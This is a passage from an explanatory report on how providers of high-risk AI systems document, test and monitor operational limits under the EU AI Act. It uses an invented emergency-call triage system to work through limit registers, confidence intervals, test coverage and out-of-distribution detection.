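The intended purpose comes first, because a limit only makes sense relative to a promised use. Article 3(12), in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended text, defines it as the use the provider intends, "including the specific context and conditions of use". The provider specifies that use in the instructions for use, the technical documentation, and its promotional and sales material. If a provider restricted the call system to the local language in the instructions but promised in its sales slides that the system "understands every caller", it could hardly rely on the instructions alone. The European Commission seems to take a similar view of disclaimers in its draft guidelines on classification. According to the newsletter p4sc4l, a provider can't write "not for high-risk use" in its terms while marketing the system as useful for hiring or border control.

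Under Article 10(4), the training, validation and testing data must take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system, as far as the intended purpose requires. If all the recordings came from one large city, the provider must consider how calls differ in a mountain district, where mobile reception is worse and more callers report farm accidents. Article 10(2) also requires the provider to identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance and work out how to address them. A gap that the provider can't close before release may become an operational limit.

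Article 15(3) requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions. For the call system, that would mean the 96% sensitivity and a figure for false alarms. Article 13(3) requires the instructions to describe known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect the expected accuracy. They must also describe circumstances that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, whether in intended use or under foreseeable misuse. A performance figure, together with the circumstances in which it may not hold, amounts to an operational limit.

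The technical documentation under Article 11 is for the authorities. The provider must complete it before release and keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the minimum contents, which include the system's "capabilities and limitations in performance", foreseeable unintended outcomes, and signed and dated test reports. The provider must also explain why its metrics suit the system. Since the 2026 amendment, small mid-caps as well as smaller firms may use a simplified form, which the Commission must draw up. The form simplifies how they present the Annex IV elements but removes none, so a start-up must still describe its system's limitations.

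None of these provisions specifies how precise a limit must be. The Commission intends to publish further guidelines on complying with the high-risk obligations, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), and those might help.

### Who can read the limits, and for how long?

| Document | Readers | Content on limits | Minimum retention |
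|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Authorities, and a notified body where one takes part | Limitations, accuracy for particular groups, test reports, description of the risk management system | 10 years after release |
| Instructions for use | Deployers and, for many Annex III systems, the public | Declared accuracy, circumstances that may affect it, human oversight measures | 10 years after release, as part of the technical documentation |
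| Automatic logs | Whoever controls them, and authorities on request | Events while the system was running | 6 months |

The Act gives a control centre no general right to see the technical documentation, so a limit that appears only there can't help call-takers. Results for particular groups could easily be left out of the instructions, because Annex IV includes them in the technical documentation but Article 13(3) requires them in the instructions only "when appropriate". In the earlier illustration, the system did worse for people who spoke the local language with difficulty. An authority that asked for the technical documentation would see this difference. A provider that left it out of the instructions on the ground that deployers don't need it would have a weak argument, because the control centre could use it to tell call-takers not to rely on the system for these callers.

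Authorities must keep the information they receive confidential. The public can learn more from the instructions, because Annex VIII requires providers to enter them in the EU database for high-risk systems, except for systems used in law enforcement, migration and border control. A patients' association could look up the declared limits of the call system before the local control centre buys it.

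The retention periods are poorly matched. The ten years begin when the provider releases the system, so if the system stays in service for fifteen years, the duty to keep its file ends while people are still using it. The logs may be deleted much sooner, so a family that asks two years after a death whether the call fell outside a stated limit might find a record of the limit but no log of the call.

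Annex IV requires a detailed description of the risk management system, but Article 18, which sets the ten-year retention period, doesn't mention the risk management file. Providers should still keep the file for the full ten years, because Article 21 requires them to demonstrate compliance when an authority makes a reasoned request.

### Four statements that are easy to confuse

A heading such as "Limitations" can cover four different statements:

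- A forbidden use is one that the provider excludes from the intended purpose. For example, the control centre must not send callers marked "other" to a recorded message.
- An untested condition is one for which the provider has no evidence. The test recordings contained no calls in foreign languages, so nobody knows how many such emergencies the system would catch.
- A weak condition is one that the provider tested, with poor results. The system might catch fewer emergencies on noisy phone lines, by an amount the provider has measured.
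- A hand-over condition is one in which the system must stop or leave the decision to a person. If the caller is silent, for instance, the call-taker sets the priority.

A product for sorting calls to a public emergency number has to allow for callers who don't speak the local language, because the control centre doesn't choose who rings. The provider therefore can't forbid foreign-language use just because it hasn't tested it, though it may be tempted to because forbidding a use is easier than testing it. It should instead describe foreign languages as untested and hand those calls over to a person.

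If the instructions mention "reduced performance" in other languages that the provider has not tested, a shift supervisor will assume that someone measured the reduction and found it tolerable. It is worse for a provider to call noisy lines untested when it has poor results for them, because it is then withholding a known circumstance that affects accuracy, which Article 13(3) requires it to disclose.

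A hand-over condition also requires action during the call, so the provider has to build a way to detect when the condition is met. In the example, the system has only two outputs, so if the software withheld the life-threatening mark on a noisy line, the call would look like any other that can wait. The provider therefore has to add a third output, "not assessed", that makes the call-taker decide at once.

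### A register of limits

The Act prescribes no format for limits. A provider can keep them in a single register and copy the text from there into the instructions and the technical documentation. Automated driving has a related tool, the operational design domain, which lists the conditions a system is designed for. A register of limits also records what happens outside those conditions.

The entries below use further invented figures for the same 1,000 life-threatening test calls. On 800 of them, speech was at least 10 decibels louder than the background (at least ten times as powerful), and the system caught 784, or 98%. On the other 200, the difference was between 0 and 10 decibels, and the system caught 176, or 88%. In total it caught 960 of the 1,000 calls, which is the declared 96%.

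| Field | Untested language | Noisy phone line | Changed mix of callers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | Caller speaks a language other than the local one | Speech less than 10 decibels louder than the background | People who speak the local language with difficulty make more than 20% of life-threatening calls |
| Tested range | Local language only | Down to 0 decibels | A share of 10% |
| Evidence | Description of the test data | Test report, results by noise level | Test report, results by group; the 20% comes from a calculation |
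| Expected performance inside | 96% sensitivity | 98% sensitivity | At least 94% sensitivity overall |
| Expected behaviour outside | Unknown; the system may give an urgent call a low score without any warning | 88% between 0 and 10 decibels; unknown below 0 | About 92% at a share of 30% |
| Means of detection | Call-taker recognises that the language is foreign | Software measures the noise on every call | Call-takers record language difficulties; the centre calculates the share every month |
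| Required action | Call-taker selects "not assessed" and sets the priority | Software shows "not assessed"; call-taker sets the priority | Centre informs the provider, which tests again and corrects the declared figure |
| Responsible person | Shift supervisor at the centre | Provider's head of engineering | Centre's quality manager |
| Review date | 1 July 2028 | 1 July 2028 | 1 April 2028 |
| Linked hazard | Life-threatening call scored too low | Life-threatening call scored too low | Life-threatening call scored too low; worse service for a minority |

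The entry on the mix of callers shows that a system can miss its target even if the software doesn't change. In the illustration, sensitivity is 80% for people who speak the local language with difficulty and about 97.8% for everyone else. If the first group makes up a share *p* of life-threatening calls, overall sensitivity is 0.80*p* + 0.978(1 − *p*). This is 96% at the tested share of 10%, 94.2% at 20% and 92.4% at 30%. It falls below the required 94% when the share exceeds about 21%, so the provider sets the limit at 20%. The calculation assumes that sensitivity within each group stays the same, which only a new test can confirm.

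The 80% is a weakness whatever the share of these calls, and it needs its own entry. If call-takers handle these calls under that entry, a growing share will no longer lower the system's results but will add to the call-takers' work.

Handing calls on noisy lines to call-takers also rests on an assumption. At 50 life-threatening calls a day, about 10 would come over noisy lines, and the system would miss 1.2 of them. Call-takers would miss 0.8 if they catch 92% of these calls, the rate the provider assumes for all calls. But people also hear less on a bad line, and if call-takers catch only 85% there, they would miss about 1.5, more than the system. The provider should therefore measure how many of these calls they catch on noisy lines before it settles on this action.

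Some of the fields mainly keep limits from being neglected. A limit with no responsible person will probably go unchecked, and a review date sets when the regular review that Article 9 requires will happen. An entry with no linked hazard may be trivial, or the provider's list of hazards may be incomplete.

The complete register belongs in the risk management file. Article 13(2) requires instructions to be concise and complete, and including a sixty-entry register would make that difficult. The provider can reasonably leave internal details, such as the names of test reports, out of the instructions, but should include every condition that the deployer must recognise or act on.

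### Vague and precise wording

A provider could state the second limit as "Performance may vary in noisy environments." That sentence would be true of almost any system that processes speech, and no test result could contradict it. It doesn't help a control centre decide whether its own lines are too noisy.

A precise version would read: "When speech was less than 10 decibels louder than the background, the system caught 176 of 200 life-threatening test calls (88%), compared with 784 of 800 (98%) on clearer lines. We have not tested it on calls where speech is quieter than the background. On all calls below this 10-decibel margin, the screen shows 'not assessed' and the call-taker must set the priority." A control centre can compare these conditions with those on its own lines, and an authority can check the figures against the test report.

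Vague wording is common. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) criticises general disclaimers such as "may generate harmful content". Such disclaimers don't specify how the developer tested the model, which failures it observed, or under what adversarial conditions safety declines, so nobody can use them to assess a risk.

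It is unclear whether the vague sentence would satisfy the AI Act. Article 13(3) requires the provider to name circumstances that may affect accuracy, and noise is one, but it doesn't expressly require the size of the effect. However, Article 13(1) requires enough transparency for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and they can't do that without knowing whether noise lowers accuracy by one percentage point or ten. A provider that has the figures should therefore publish them.

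Precise figures can also mislead. The 88% comes from 200 calls, perhaps with only one kind of noise, such as traffic, and the system might do much worse on calls from a crowded stadium. The provider should state how many calls it tested and describe them, so that readers don't assume the figure holds in all conditions.

### Does a list of limits only shift the blame?

A sceptical deployer could object that all this mainly protects the provider. Article 26(1) obliges deployers to take measures to use a high-risk system according to its instructions. Every limit in those instructions can become a duty for the control centre, while the provider only has to write a sentence to add one. If someone dies after a call on a noisy line, the provider can point to the instructions, and the call-taker has to explain why nobody acted on them.

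Under the order of measures in Article 9(5), a warning can't replace a technically feasible improvement. For the noisy lines, the provider would have to show that it tried training on noisy recordings, or explain why that would not have worked. The "not assessed" output is itself a design measure, and it protects callers even when control centre staff forget the instructions.

A warning must also suit the deployer's knowledge and working conditions. "Do not rely on the system if the recording quality is inadequate" fails this test because a call-taker can't judge recording quality in the first seconds of a call. Such wording shifts blame, because it imposes a duty the deployer can't fulfil.

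However, this reply depends on enforcement. Providers of most Annex III systems assess their own systems, and the deployer sees the warning but not the record of what the provider tried first. Before signing a contract, a control centre could ask for that record and for the share of calls that fall outside the limits. In the example, a fifth of the life-threatening calls fall outside the limits because of noise alone. The provider may still be right to hand those calls over, but its product then sorts only four-fifths of the life-threatening calls, and the price and staffing should reflect that.

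Leaving limits out of the documentation would not protect deployers either. The system would perform just as poorly on noisy lines, and the control centre would discover this through its own missed calls.

### How well do providers document limits now?

Because the AI Act's documentation duties don't apply yet, the evidence comes from other settings. Much of it concerns model cards, which are short documents where developers describe a model's uses, performance and limitations. These cards are mostly voluntary and cover models rather than complete systems.

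*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani et al., 2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a public model-sharing platform, using data from October 2022. Only 17.4% had a completed section on limitations, compared with 74.3% for training. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 39% had a completed limitations section, but 89.2% of those sections contained disclaimers. A typical disclaimer was that the model was "not intended for production", which rules out a use without describing any condition or test result. The study identified sections by keyword, so it could have missed limits described elsewhere in a card.

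The same team tested whether better cards affect use. One researcher wrote detailed cards, averaging 40 minutes each, for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Weekly downloads of those models then rose moderately compared with a control group. Fuller documentation apparently didn't deter users, though the experiment didn't test whether they used the models more safely.

Newer surveys suggest that nearly all popular models now have cards, but that the content is still uneven. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 Hugging Face cards and found that roughly 60% mentioned uses outside the model's scope. Developers often mentioned limitations but rarely described them in depth. Information on usage appeared under 97 different headings, which makes it hard for a buyer to compare models.

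Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most downloaded open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) in January 2026. Of these, 99.6% had a model card and 75.2% had safety-specific fields, but only 21.2% had an acceptable use policy, which sets out prohibited or restricted uses. More popular models did not have more thorough documentation. The researchers measured thoroughness by counting keywords, but a card can contain many safety terms without stating a usable limit.

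Surveys of this kind may make documentation look worse than it is. *ES-Trace* (2026), an audit of how developers of code-generation models disclose ethical sourcing, found that model cards can omit evidence that linked documents contain. Linked documents could also state operational limits that model cards omit. But some subjects in the audit, such as labour, remained poorly documented even when the auditors followed the links.

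Medical devices are a closer comparison, because a regulator reviews them before sale. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes summaries of its decisions. Researchers scored the summaries for 1,012 AI devices authorised up to December 2024 on 17 aspects of transparency, and the average score was 3.3. More than half of the summaries included no performance metric. After the FDA issued principles for good machine learning practice in 2021, the average rose by only 0.88 points.

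Reporting is not much better for the newest devices in that period. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers the 168 devices authorised in 2024. Fewer than a fifth came with complete figures for sensitivity and specificity (the share of negative cases that a device correctly leaves unmarked). Only 15.5% of the summaries reported patients' race or ethnicity. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that the demographics of study participants were unreported for 95.5% of the devices it examined. Without that information, a hospital can't tell whether its patients fall within the tested range.

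Manufacturers may have given the FDA much more than the summaries contain, so these studies measure only what outsiders can read, which is what matters to a deployer. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* scored the public documentation of 14 healthcare products in five categories, one of which was caveats for deployment. Total scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9%. All 14 products specified what input data they needed, but only 3 stated when the developers had collected the training data. A hospital would need that date to judge whether its equipment and patients have changed since then.

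Even complete documentation would not show whether a device helps patients. A manufacturer can state accurately how often its software detects a disease on a scan without knowing whether patients live longer as a result. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* reviewed every AI device on the FDA's list up to 5 December 2025 and searched for published outcome studies and registered trials. Only 3 of the 1,357 devices had been tested on patient outcomes, which is strikingly low even if the automated search missed some studies.

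## How much testing does a stated limit need?

A limit such as the 10-decibel margin for noisy phone lines is only as reliable as the tests run above and below it. The AI Act sets no minimum amount of testing, so a provider has to find its methods elsewhere. Engineers in automated driving and aviation have developed ways to list operating conditions and check that tests cover them, and a provider can use ordinary statistics to calculate how many test cases a claim needs.

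### The operational design domain

The operational design domain (ODD) is the list of conditions a system is designed for. It comes from J3016, the engineering society SAE's standard for levels of driving automation. The SAE definition, which BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) reproduces, covers limits on surroundings, geography and time of day, and traffic or road features that must be present or absent. ASAM, a standards association for the car industry, gives the examples of a motorway system designed only for dry, divided four-lane roads and a slow shuttle that follows fixed routes through a town with pedestrians and cyclists.

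ISO 34503, published in August 2023, standardises the format. It specifies a hierarchical taxonomy of conditions, with static and dynamic attributes (ISO, 2023). A developer breaks down a broad heading such as weather until a tester can measure each entry. Rain, for example, would be given as a range in millimetres per hour rather than as "light rain".

The list of operating conditions is a claim that the developer has to prove. Under University of York guidance on autonomous vehicles, the developer should show that the vehicle operates safely within the defined conditions and detects when they no longer hold. If the developer can't show enough safety, it may have to restrict the conditions further. The same rule can apply to an emergency-call system, but that system has to hand the call to a person when conditions change because it can't stop at the roadside as a vehicle can.

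### How aviation adapted the idea to machine learning

EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, applies the idea at two levels in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. An operational domain describes the conditions for the whole system, and an ODD describes them in more detail for the component that contains the model. The ODD can include properties of the sensors, such as a microphone's sensitivity. Its ranges may also be narrower than the operational domain's if the model performs well enough only in part of that domain. In the call system, the control centre accepts calls on any line, but the provider vouches for the model only above 10 decibels.

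EASA also distinguishes between complete and representative test data. Complete data reach every part of the domain, while representative data follow the distribution the system will meet in use. A random sample of real calls is representative but might include no calls from children. If the provider instead tested 500 clear and 500 noisy calls, it would learn more about noise, but the overall result would mislead. At the rates already measured, the system would catch 490 of the clear calls and 440 of the noisy ones, or 93% in total, and would seem to fail the 94% requirement. The provider would have to weight the two results by their shares of real calls, which gives 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 88% = 96%.

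None of this guidance is binding yet. EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to a conference paper by EASA (2026). On its page for the proposal, the agency describes it as a response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA also hopes to extend the framework to further fields of aviation. Public comments closed in March 2026. On 10 September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that the agency still had to respond to the comments and that a second proposal would adapt the general rules to individual fields. EASA (2026) also opened a draft third issue of the concept paper for comment until 12 August, which adds further AI techniques and more advanced automation.

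The guidance also leaves much of the engineering to the applicant. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) criticises EASA's framework for offering little help in turning operational assumptions into an ODD and then into a network. EASA concedes that judging completeness usually takes extensive expert work in each case.

### Checking coverage, and why the combinations run out of control

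To check coverage, the provider first sets a range for each condition and divides it into bins. For the call system, it might use four noise levels, four types of connection, four types of caller and four types of complaint. One combination would be a child calling on a mobile phone, with moderate noise, about someone who can't breathe. There are 4⁴ = 256 combinations, so 1,000 test calls about life-threatening emergencies would average about four per combination, but they wouldn't be spread evenly, so some combinations would have fewer.

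Ten conditions with four bins each give 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. The 1,000 calls could cover fewer than 0.1% of them. At 50 life-threatening calls a day, collecting one call for every combination would take at least 57 years.

An aviation example shows how far engineers can reduce the number. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, studied VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. They started with five variables: relative altitude, the vertical speeds of both aircraft, the time until the aircraft are closest, and the previous advice. Dividing these into 100, 32, 32, 60 and 9 bins, respectively, gives 55,296,000 combinations.

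The team first merged all previous advice into one bin and held the other aircraft's vertical speed fixed, which left 192,000 combinations. It then removed cases that physically could not end in a near-collision. An aircraft can change altitude by at most 3,200 feet a minute, so with *t* minutes left, a conflict is possible only if the aircraft are now within 100 + 3,200*t* feet of each other vertically. With ten seconds left, that is about 630 feet. The team also removed encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically, which left 76,416 combinations.

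Earlier experiments had produced 1.97 million rows of data, but these covered only 2,001 of the remaining combinations, or 2.62%. The team had not designed those experiments for coverage, so the low figure is not evidence against VerticalCAS, but it shows that even a very large data set can leave most of a domain empty. The method also lists the empty combinations, which testers can use to build new scenarios.

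The two reductions deserve different degrees of trust. The physical limit removes only cases that can't matter, as long as the assumptions about vertical speed hold. Fixing the other aircraft's vertical speed is a simplification for the case study, and it accounts for much of the drop in the number of combinations. Even 100% coverage of the 76,416 combinations would not show that the tests had covered cases where the other aircraft climbs or dives.

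Coverage is also a weak test of performance. Stefani and colleagues count a combination as covered once one test case falls within it, even if the system gives the wrong advice there. They describe coverage as necessary but not sufficient for safety. A provider still needs enough test cases, with good results, to support a performance figure.

The call system's provider can't test every combination of conditions to that standard, but it can test pairs that seem likely to interact, such as noise and a child's voice, and treat the rest as less certain. It can also skip combinations for which a stated limit already requires a transfer to a call-taker. The documentation should name the combinations that the provider tested, since "all conditions tested" could mean that it tested each condition separately.

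### Inside every range and still unfamiliar

An input can lie within every listed range and still be unlike anything in the test data, for example because the test set lacks a particular combination of conditions. It may contain many children and many noisy calls but no child on a noisy line. EASA recognises this problem, and its concept paper allows the range for one condition to depend on the value of another.

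A second reason is that the list omits something important. Suppose an injured person is hiding from an intruder and whispers into the phone. The room is silent, so the whisper is 12 decibels louder than the background, and the caller speaks the local language on a good connection. Every listed condition is within range, but the vocal cords don't vibrate in a whisper, so the call sounds different from every test recording. The provider can add whispering to the list once someone thinks of it, but no list will contain everything that matters.

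The model may also group inputs differently from the people who wrote the list. Stefani and colleagues point out that a network's internal representation can place different inputs close together or similar ones far apart, so testing the listed conditions evenly doesn't guarantee even coverage of that representation. A stated range can therefore support a claim about tested conditions, but the provider also needs a way to detect unfamiliar inputs during use.

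### From test results to a defensible boundary

The 96% sensitivity comes from 1,000 calls, and another 1,000 would have given a slightly different result. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If testers repeated the test many times with new random samples, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the system's true sensitivity.

The simplest formula, *s* ± 1.96√(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*), works badly when the result is close to 100% or the sample is small. Here *s* is the share of calls caught and *n* the number of calls. For 39 catches in 40 calls, it gives an interval from 92.7% to 102.3%, which is impossible at the top and too optimistic at the bottom. Wilson's formula avoids both problems. With *z* = 1.96, its two ends are:

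[*s* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The first three rows below use the test results already given. For the last row, suppose that 40 of the 200 noisy calls had speech 8 to 10 decibels louder than the background, and the system caught 39 of them.

| Test calls | Caught | Sensitivity | 95% interval | At least 94%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 960 of 1,000 | 96% | 94.6% to 97.0% | Supported |
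| 10 decibels or more | 784 of 800 | 98% | 96.8% to 98.8% | Supported |
| Below 10 decibels | 176 of 200 | 88% | 82.8% to 91.8% | Contradicted |
| Only 8 to 10 decibels | 39 of 40 | 97.5% | 87.1% to 99.6% | Not shown |

The provider wants to lower the limit from 10 decibels to 8 so that call-takers have fewer calls to assess themselves. In testing, the system caught 39 of 40 calls between 8 and 10 decibels, or 97.5%, which is higher than the figure for all calls. But 40 calls are too few to support the claim of at least 94% sensitivity in this band, because the result is also compatible with a true sensitivity of 88%. The limit should stay at 10 decibels until the provider has tested more calls.

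The table also shows that the provider's original pass mark was too low. It required 940 catches in 1,000 calls, but the interval for exactly 940 starts at 92.4%, so that result would not have supported a promise of "at least 94%". The system needed at least 955 catches to support that promise. It caught 960, which meets both pass marks, but the provider should have written the stricter one into its test plan.

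### How many calls are enough?

There is a simple minimum for a condition in which the system misses nothing. If its true sensitivity were only 94%, it would catch *n* independent calls in a row with probability 0.94ⁿ. To claim at least 94% with 95% confidence, the provider needs this probability to be no more than 5%:

0.94ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.94 = 48.4

The provider therefore needs at least 49 calls if the system misses none, 78 if it misses one, and 103 if it misses two. These figures assign the whole 5% risk of error to the mistake of passing a system whose sensitivity is below 94%. The intervals in the table allow only 2.5% for that mistake, and by that stricter standard the provider needs at least 60 calls without a miss.

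The minimum is a poor plan for a test, however. A system with a true sensitivity of 96% has only a 14% chance of catching 49 calls in a row (0.96⁴⁹), so a provider that tests just 49 will usually fail to prove a true claim. It also can't simply keep adding calls until the result looks good, because repeated checks give a weak system more chances to pass by luck. It should choose the number beforehand, using a formula such as:

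*n* ≈ [(1.96√(*r*(1 − *r*)) + 0.84√(*s*(1 − *s*))) / (*s* − *r*)]²

Here *r* is the required sensitivity and *s* is the sensitivity the provider expects. The 0.84 gives the provider an 80% chance of proving its claim if the sensitivity is in fact *s*. For *r* = 94% and *s* = 96%, the result is about 990 calls, so the test of 1,000 was a sensible size. For the band between 8 and 10 decibels, an expected sensitivity of 97.5% gives about 290 calls. Only about 2 life-threatening calls a day fall in this band, so a single control centre would need nearly five months to collect them.

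A provider with sixty limits can't do this for all of them. It should focus its testing where a wrong limit would cause the most harm. For the remaining conditions, it should either say that they are untested or report the raw counts, such as "39 of 40" rather than "97.5%", so that a control centre can see how few tests were run.

Choosing the band after seeing the results is also risky, because if the provider divides its data by noise, age, district and time of day, some small groups will have good results by chance. If the provider draws the boundary around the group with the best results, the system will probably perform worse there in use. The provider can explore old data to find a promising boundary, but it should then test that boundary on new calls.

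It is also possible to reason from the model's training instead of from a test set. EASA asks applicants for generalisation bounds, which limit the gap between errors seen in development and errors in operation. A classical bound puts this gap, with probability 1 − *δ*, below:

√([*d* ln(2*N*/*d*) + ln(1/*δ*)] / *N*)

In this formula, *N* is the number of training examples and *d* measures the complexity of the family of models. With a million examples, *d* = 10,000 and *δ* = 5%, the bound is about 23 percentage points, which is too large to support a promise of 94%. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too large for neural networks without an unreasonable amount of data, and accepts bounds from a large, separate test set as an alternative. For the call system, the intervals above serve as those bounds.

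### One new site can matter more than a thousand new cases

All these formulas assume that the test calls are independent and come from the same population as future calls. Calls from one control centre share its telephone equipment, its dialect and the habits of its call-takers. If the 1,000 recordings came from 20 centres with 50 calls each, and results within a centre had a correlation of only 0.02, they would provide as much information as about 505 independent calls (1,000 divided by 1 + (50 − 1) × 0.02 = 1.98). The interval would then start at 93.9%, so the evidence would no longer quite support the required 94%.

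If all the recordings came from one centre, no formula could estimate how results vary between centres. That variation can be large. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech and colleagues (2018) trained a network on X-rays from two US hospital systems. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a random patient with the disease a higher score than a random patient without it. The AUC was 0.931 on new patients from the same two systems, but 0.815 on patients from a third.

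Part of the explanation is that the network could recognise which hospital an image came from and use that as a shortcut to predict pneumonia. About 34% of the images from one of the two training hospitals showed pneumonia, against 1% at the other. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. The held-out test patients came from the same hospitals, so the shortcut worked for them too and made the model look better than it was.

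The second study, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong and colleagues, 2021), tested an already deployed product using data from 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The product, a model developed by Epic, was meant to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83, but the study found 0.63. At the alert threshold examined, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Different definitions of sepsis may account for some of the gap, but a hospital that relied on Epic's figures would have badly overestimated what the alerts could catch.

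A provider can look for this kind of failure by keeping whole sites out of training and testing on them separately, but testing on only a few sites doesn't prove much. If the call system reached its target at five control centres chosen at random, the provider could be 95% confident only that it would reach the target at 55% or more of all such centres (0.05^(1/5) = 0.55). This is a good reason for the provider to list the test sites in the instructions for use, and for a new control centre to run the system silently before relying on the results. At 50 life-threatening calls a day, the centre would have 1,000 after 20 days, although someone would still have to identify them.

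### Stress tests and simulated conditions

When real cases are rare, the provider can create difficult ones. In a stress test, it takes the 800 clear recordings, adds noise in steps and measures the sensitivity at each level. Because the calls stay the same, any decline must come from the noise. The resulting curve shows roughly where performance starts to fall, which helps the provider decide at which noise levels to collect real calls.

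The test is less useful for finding the exact figure. People speak louder and differently in noisy places, and adding noise to a recording afterwards doesn't reproduce this, so the system might do better or worse on real noisy calls than on altered ones. A stress test also can't show how often such noise occurs.

Simulated calls with actors let the provider test situations it has never recorded, such as a multi-vehicle crash in a tunnel. They can reveal failures in the software, but an actor who imitates breathlessness may give the model clearer signs than a patient would. In aviation, EASA's position is that test data should ideally come from real operation, with synthetic data added where appropriate, for example at the edge of the conditions in which an aircraft can fly. EASA already allows one exception, for models that stand in for a more detailed simulation.

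When a system fails in simulation, its provider has good reason to set a provisional limit and investigate. Success in simulation is only a weak reason to remove a limit, because the simulation may lack whatever makes the real situation hard.

### Real-world testing under Article 60

Only a test in operation, rather than on recordings, can show whether call-takers ignore the "not assessed" mark or whether false alarms slow the whole queue down. Article 60 of the AI Act allows providers of Annex III systems to test them in real-world conditions before release, outside the supervised environments known as regulatory sandboxes.

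The provider must submit a test plan to the market surveillance authority and get its approval. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out tacit approval. The test may last six months and can be extended once by another six. Qualified people must oversee the test and be able to reverse or disregard the system's outputs.

The Act also requires the subjects' informed consent, which is a serious obstacle for the call system because a person in cardiac arrest can't give it. The Act makes an exception for law enforcement where asking for consent would make the test impossible, but this doesn't extend to ambulance calls. The provider could argue that only the call-takers are subjects, because the Act defines a subject as someone who participates in the test. That argument is weak if the system changes a caller's place in the queue.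 Running the system silently, so that nobody sees its scores, would make the argument stronger, but then the test couldn't show how call-takers respond.

A practical alternative is to replay recorded calls to call-takers in a training room, with and without the system. This measures their reactions without delaying anyone's ambulance, although people who know they are in an exercise may pay more attention than they would on a real night shift. At the assumed rates, six months of live testing would include about 9,000 life-threatening calls, enough for a precise overall figure, but a test from January to June would miss the autumn storms.

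### The missing standards on accuracy and robustness

In August 2026, DIN listed no drafts of the European standards on accuracy and robustness, which providers might expect to settle how much testing is enough. One planned standard, prEN 18229-2, was originally going to cover both subjects, and its project began in May 2025 according to DIN. The standards bodies have since split the work. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists Part 4, on accuracy, as a new project that began on 4 August 2026. Part 5, on robustness, began on the same day.

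The old number can mislead anyone looking for the accuracy standard. DIN still titles Part 2 "Accuracy and robustness", but the description is now about transparency, and the listed draft is dated January 2027.

StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes Part 4 as a document with terminology, requirements and guidance that is not specific to any sector. Such a standard could require providers to report intervals or justify their sample sizes, but it is unlikely to set how many emergency calls a provider must test on noisy lines. If the two new parts take as long as EN 18286, they may well come too late for the high-risk rules, which start in December 2027, so providers will probably have to choose and justify their own sample sizes.

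## How can a deployed system tell that an input lies outside its tested range?

Checking an input against a list of conditions isn't enough, because a whispered call can meet every listed condition and still sound unlike anything in the provider's tests. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of check that a provider can combine. Fixed rules test known conditions, statistical detectors compare the input with the training data, and other checks examine the model's output or internal values for signs of an error.

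### Rules, statistics and signs of error

A rule compares a measured condition with a stated limit. Software can measure the noise on a phone line, read the scanner type from a medical image file, or compare a patient's age with the ages covered in testing. Rules are easy to verify, and staff can see from a failed check what is wrong. They work only for listed conditions that the system can observe. For example, a system can check a hospital patient's age, but usually not the age of someone calling a control centre. Some rules also depend on another model, such as language identification software, which may mistake a strong dialect for a foreign language.

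Statistical detection looks for out-of-distribution inputs, which differ from the model's training and test data. A simple detector for calls could measure pitch, speaking rate and pauses in the training recordings, then flag any new call with an extreme value. A whisper has no pitch, so it would stand out even if nobody had listed whispering. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign detector built for Europe. A rule based on location could exclude Chinese signs, which lie outside the detector's operating conditions, but a rare European sign lies within those conditions and may still be unfamiliar to the model because few training images contained it.

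The third check often uses the model's uncertainty. For instance, a provider can train several models separately and hand a call over when their outputs conflict.

Dario and colleagues tried all three checks on software that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The rule compared the aircraft's position and angle with the planned approach, the statistical check used brightness and three other image properties, and the third check compared values inside the network with those from correct detections. Without any checks, the model made errors on 20.2% of 2,212 test images. Together, the checks caught about half of these errors, more than twice as many as any single check. However, they also rejected 31% of all images even though the model had handled those correctly. Dario and colleagues conclude that systems with such checks are not yet available often enough for safety-critical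 use.

When the team strongly blurred the images, the statistical check caught every error because it rejected every image. The check inside the network caught about a fifth of the errors.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

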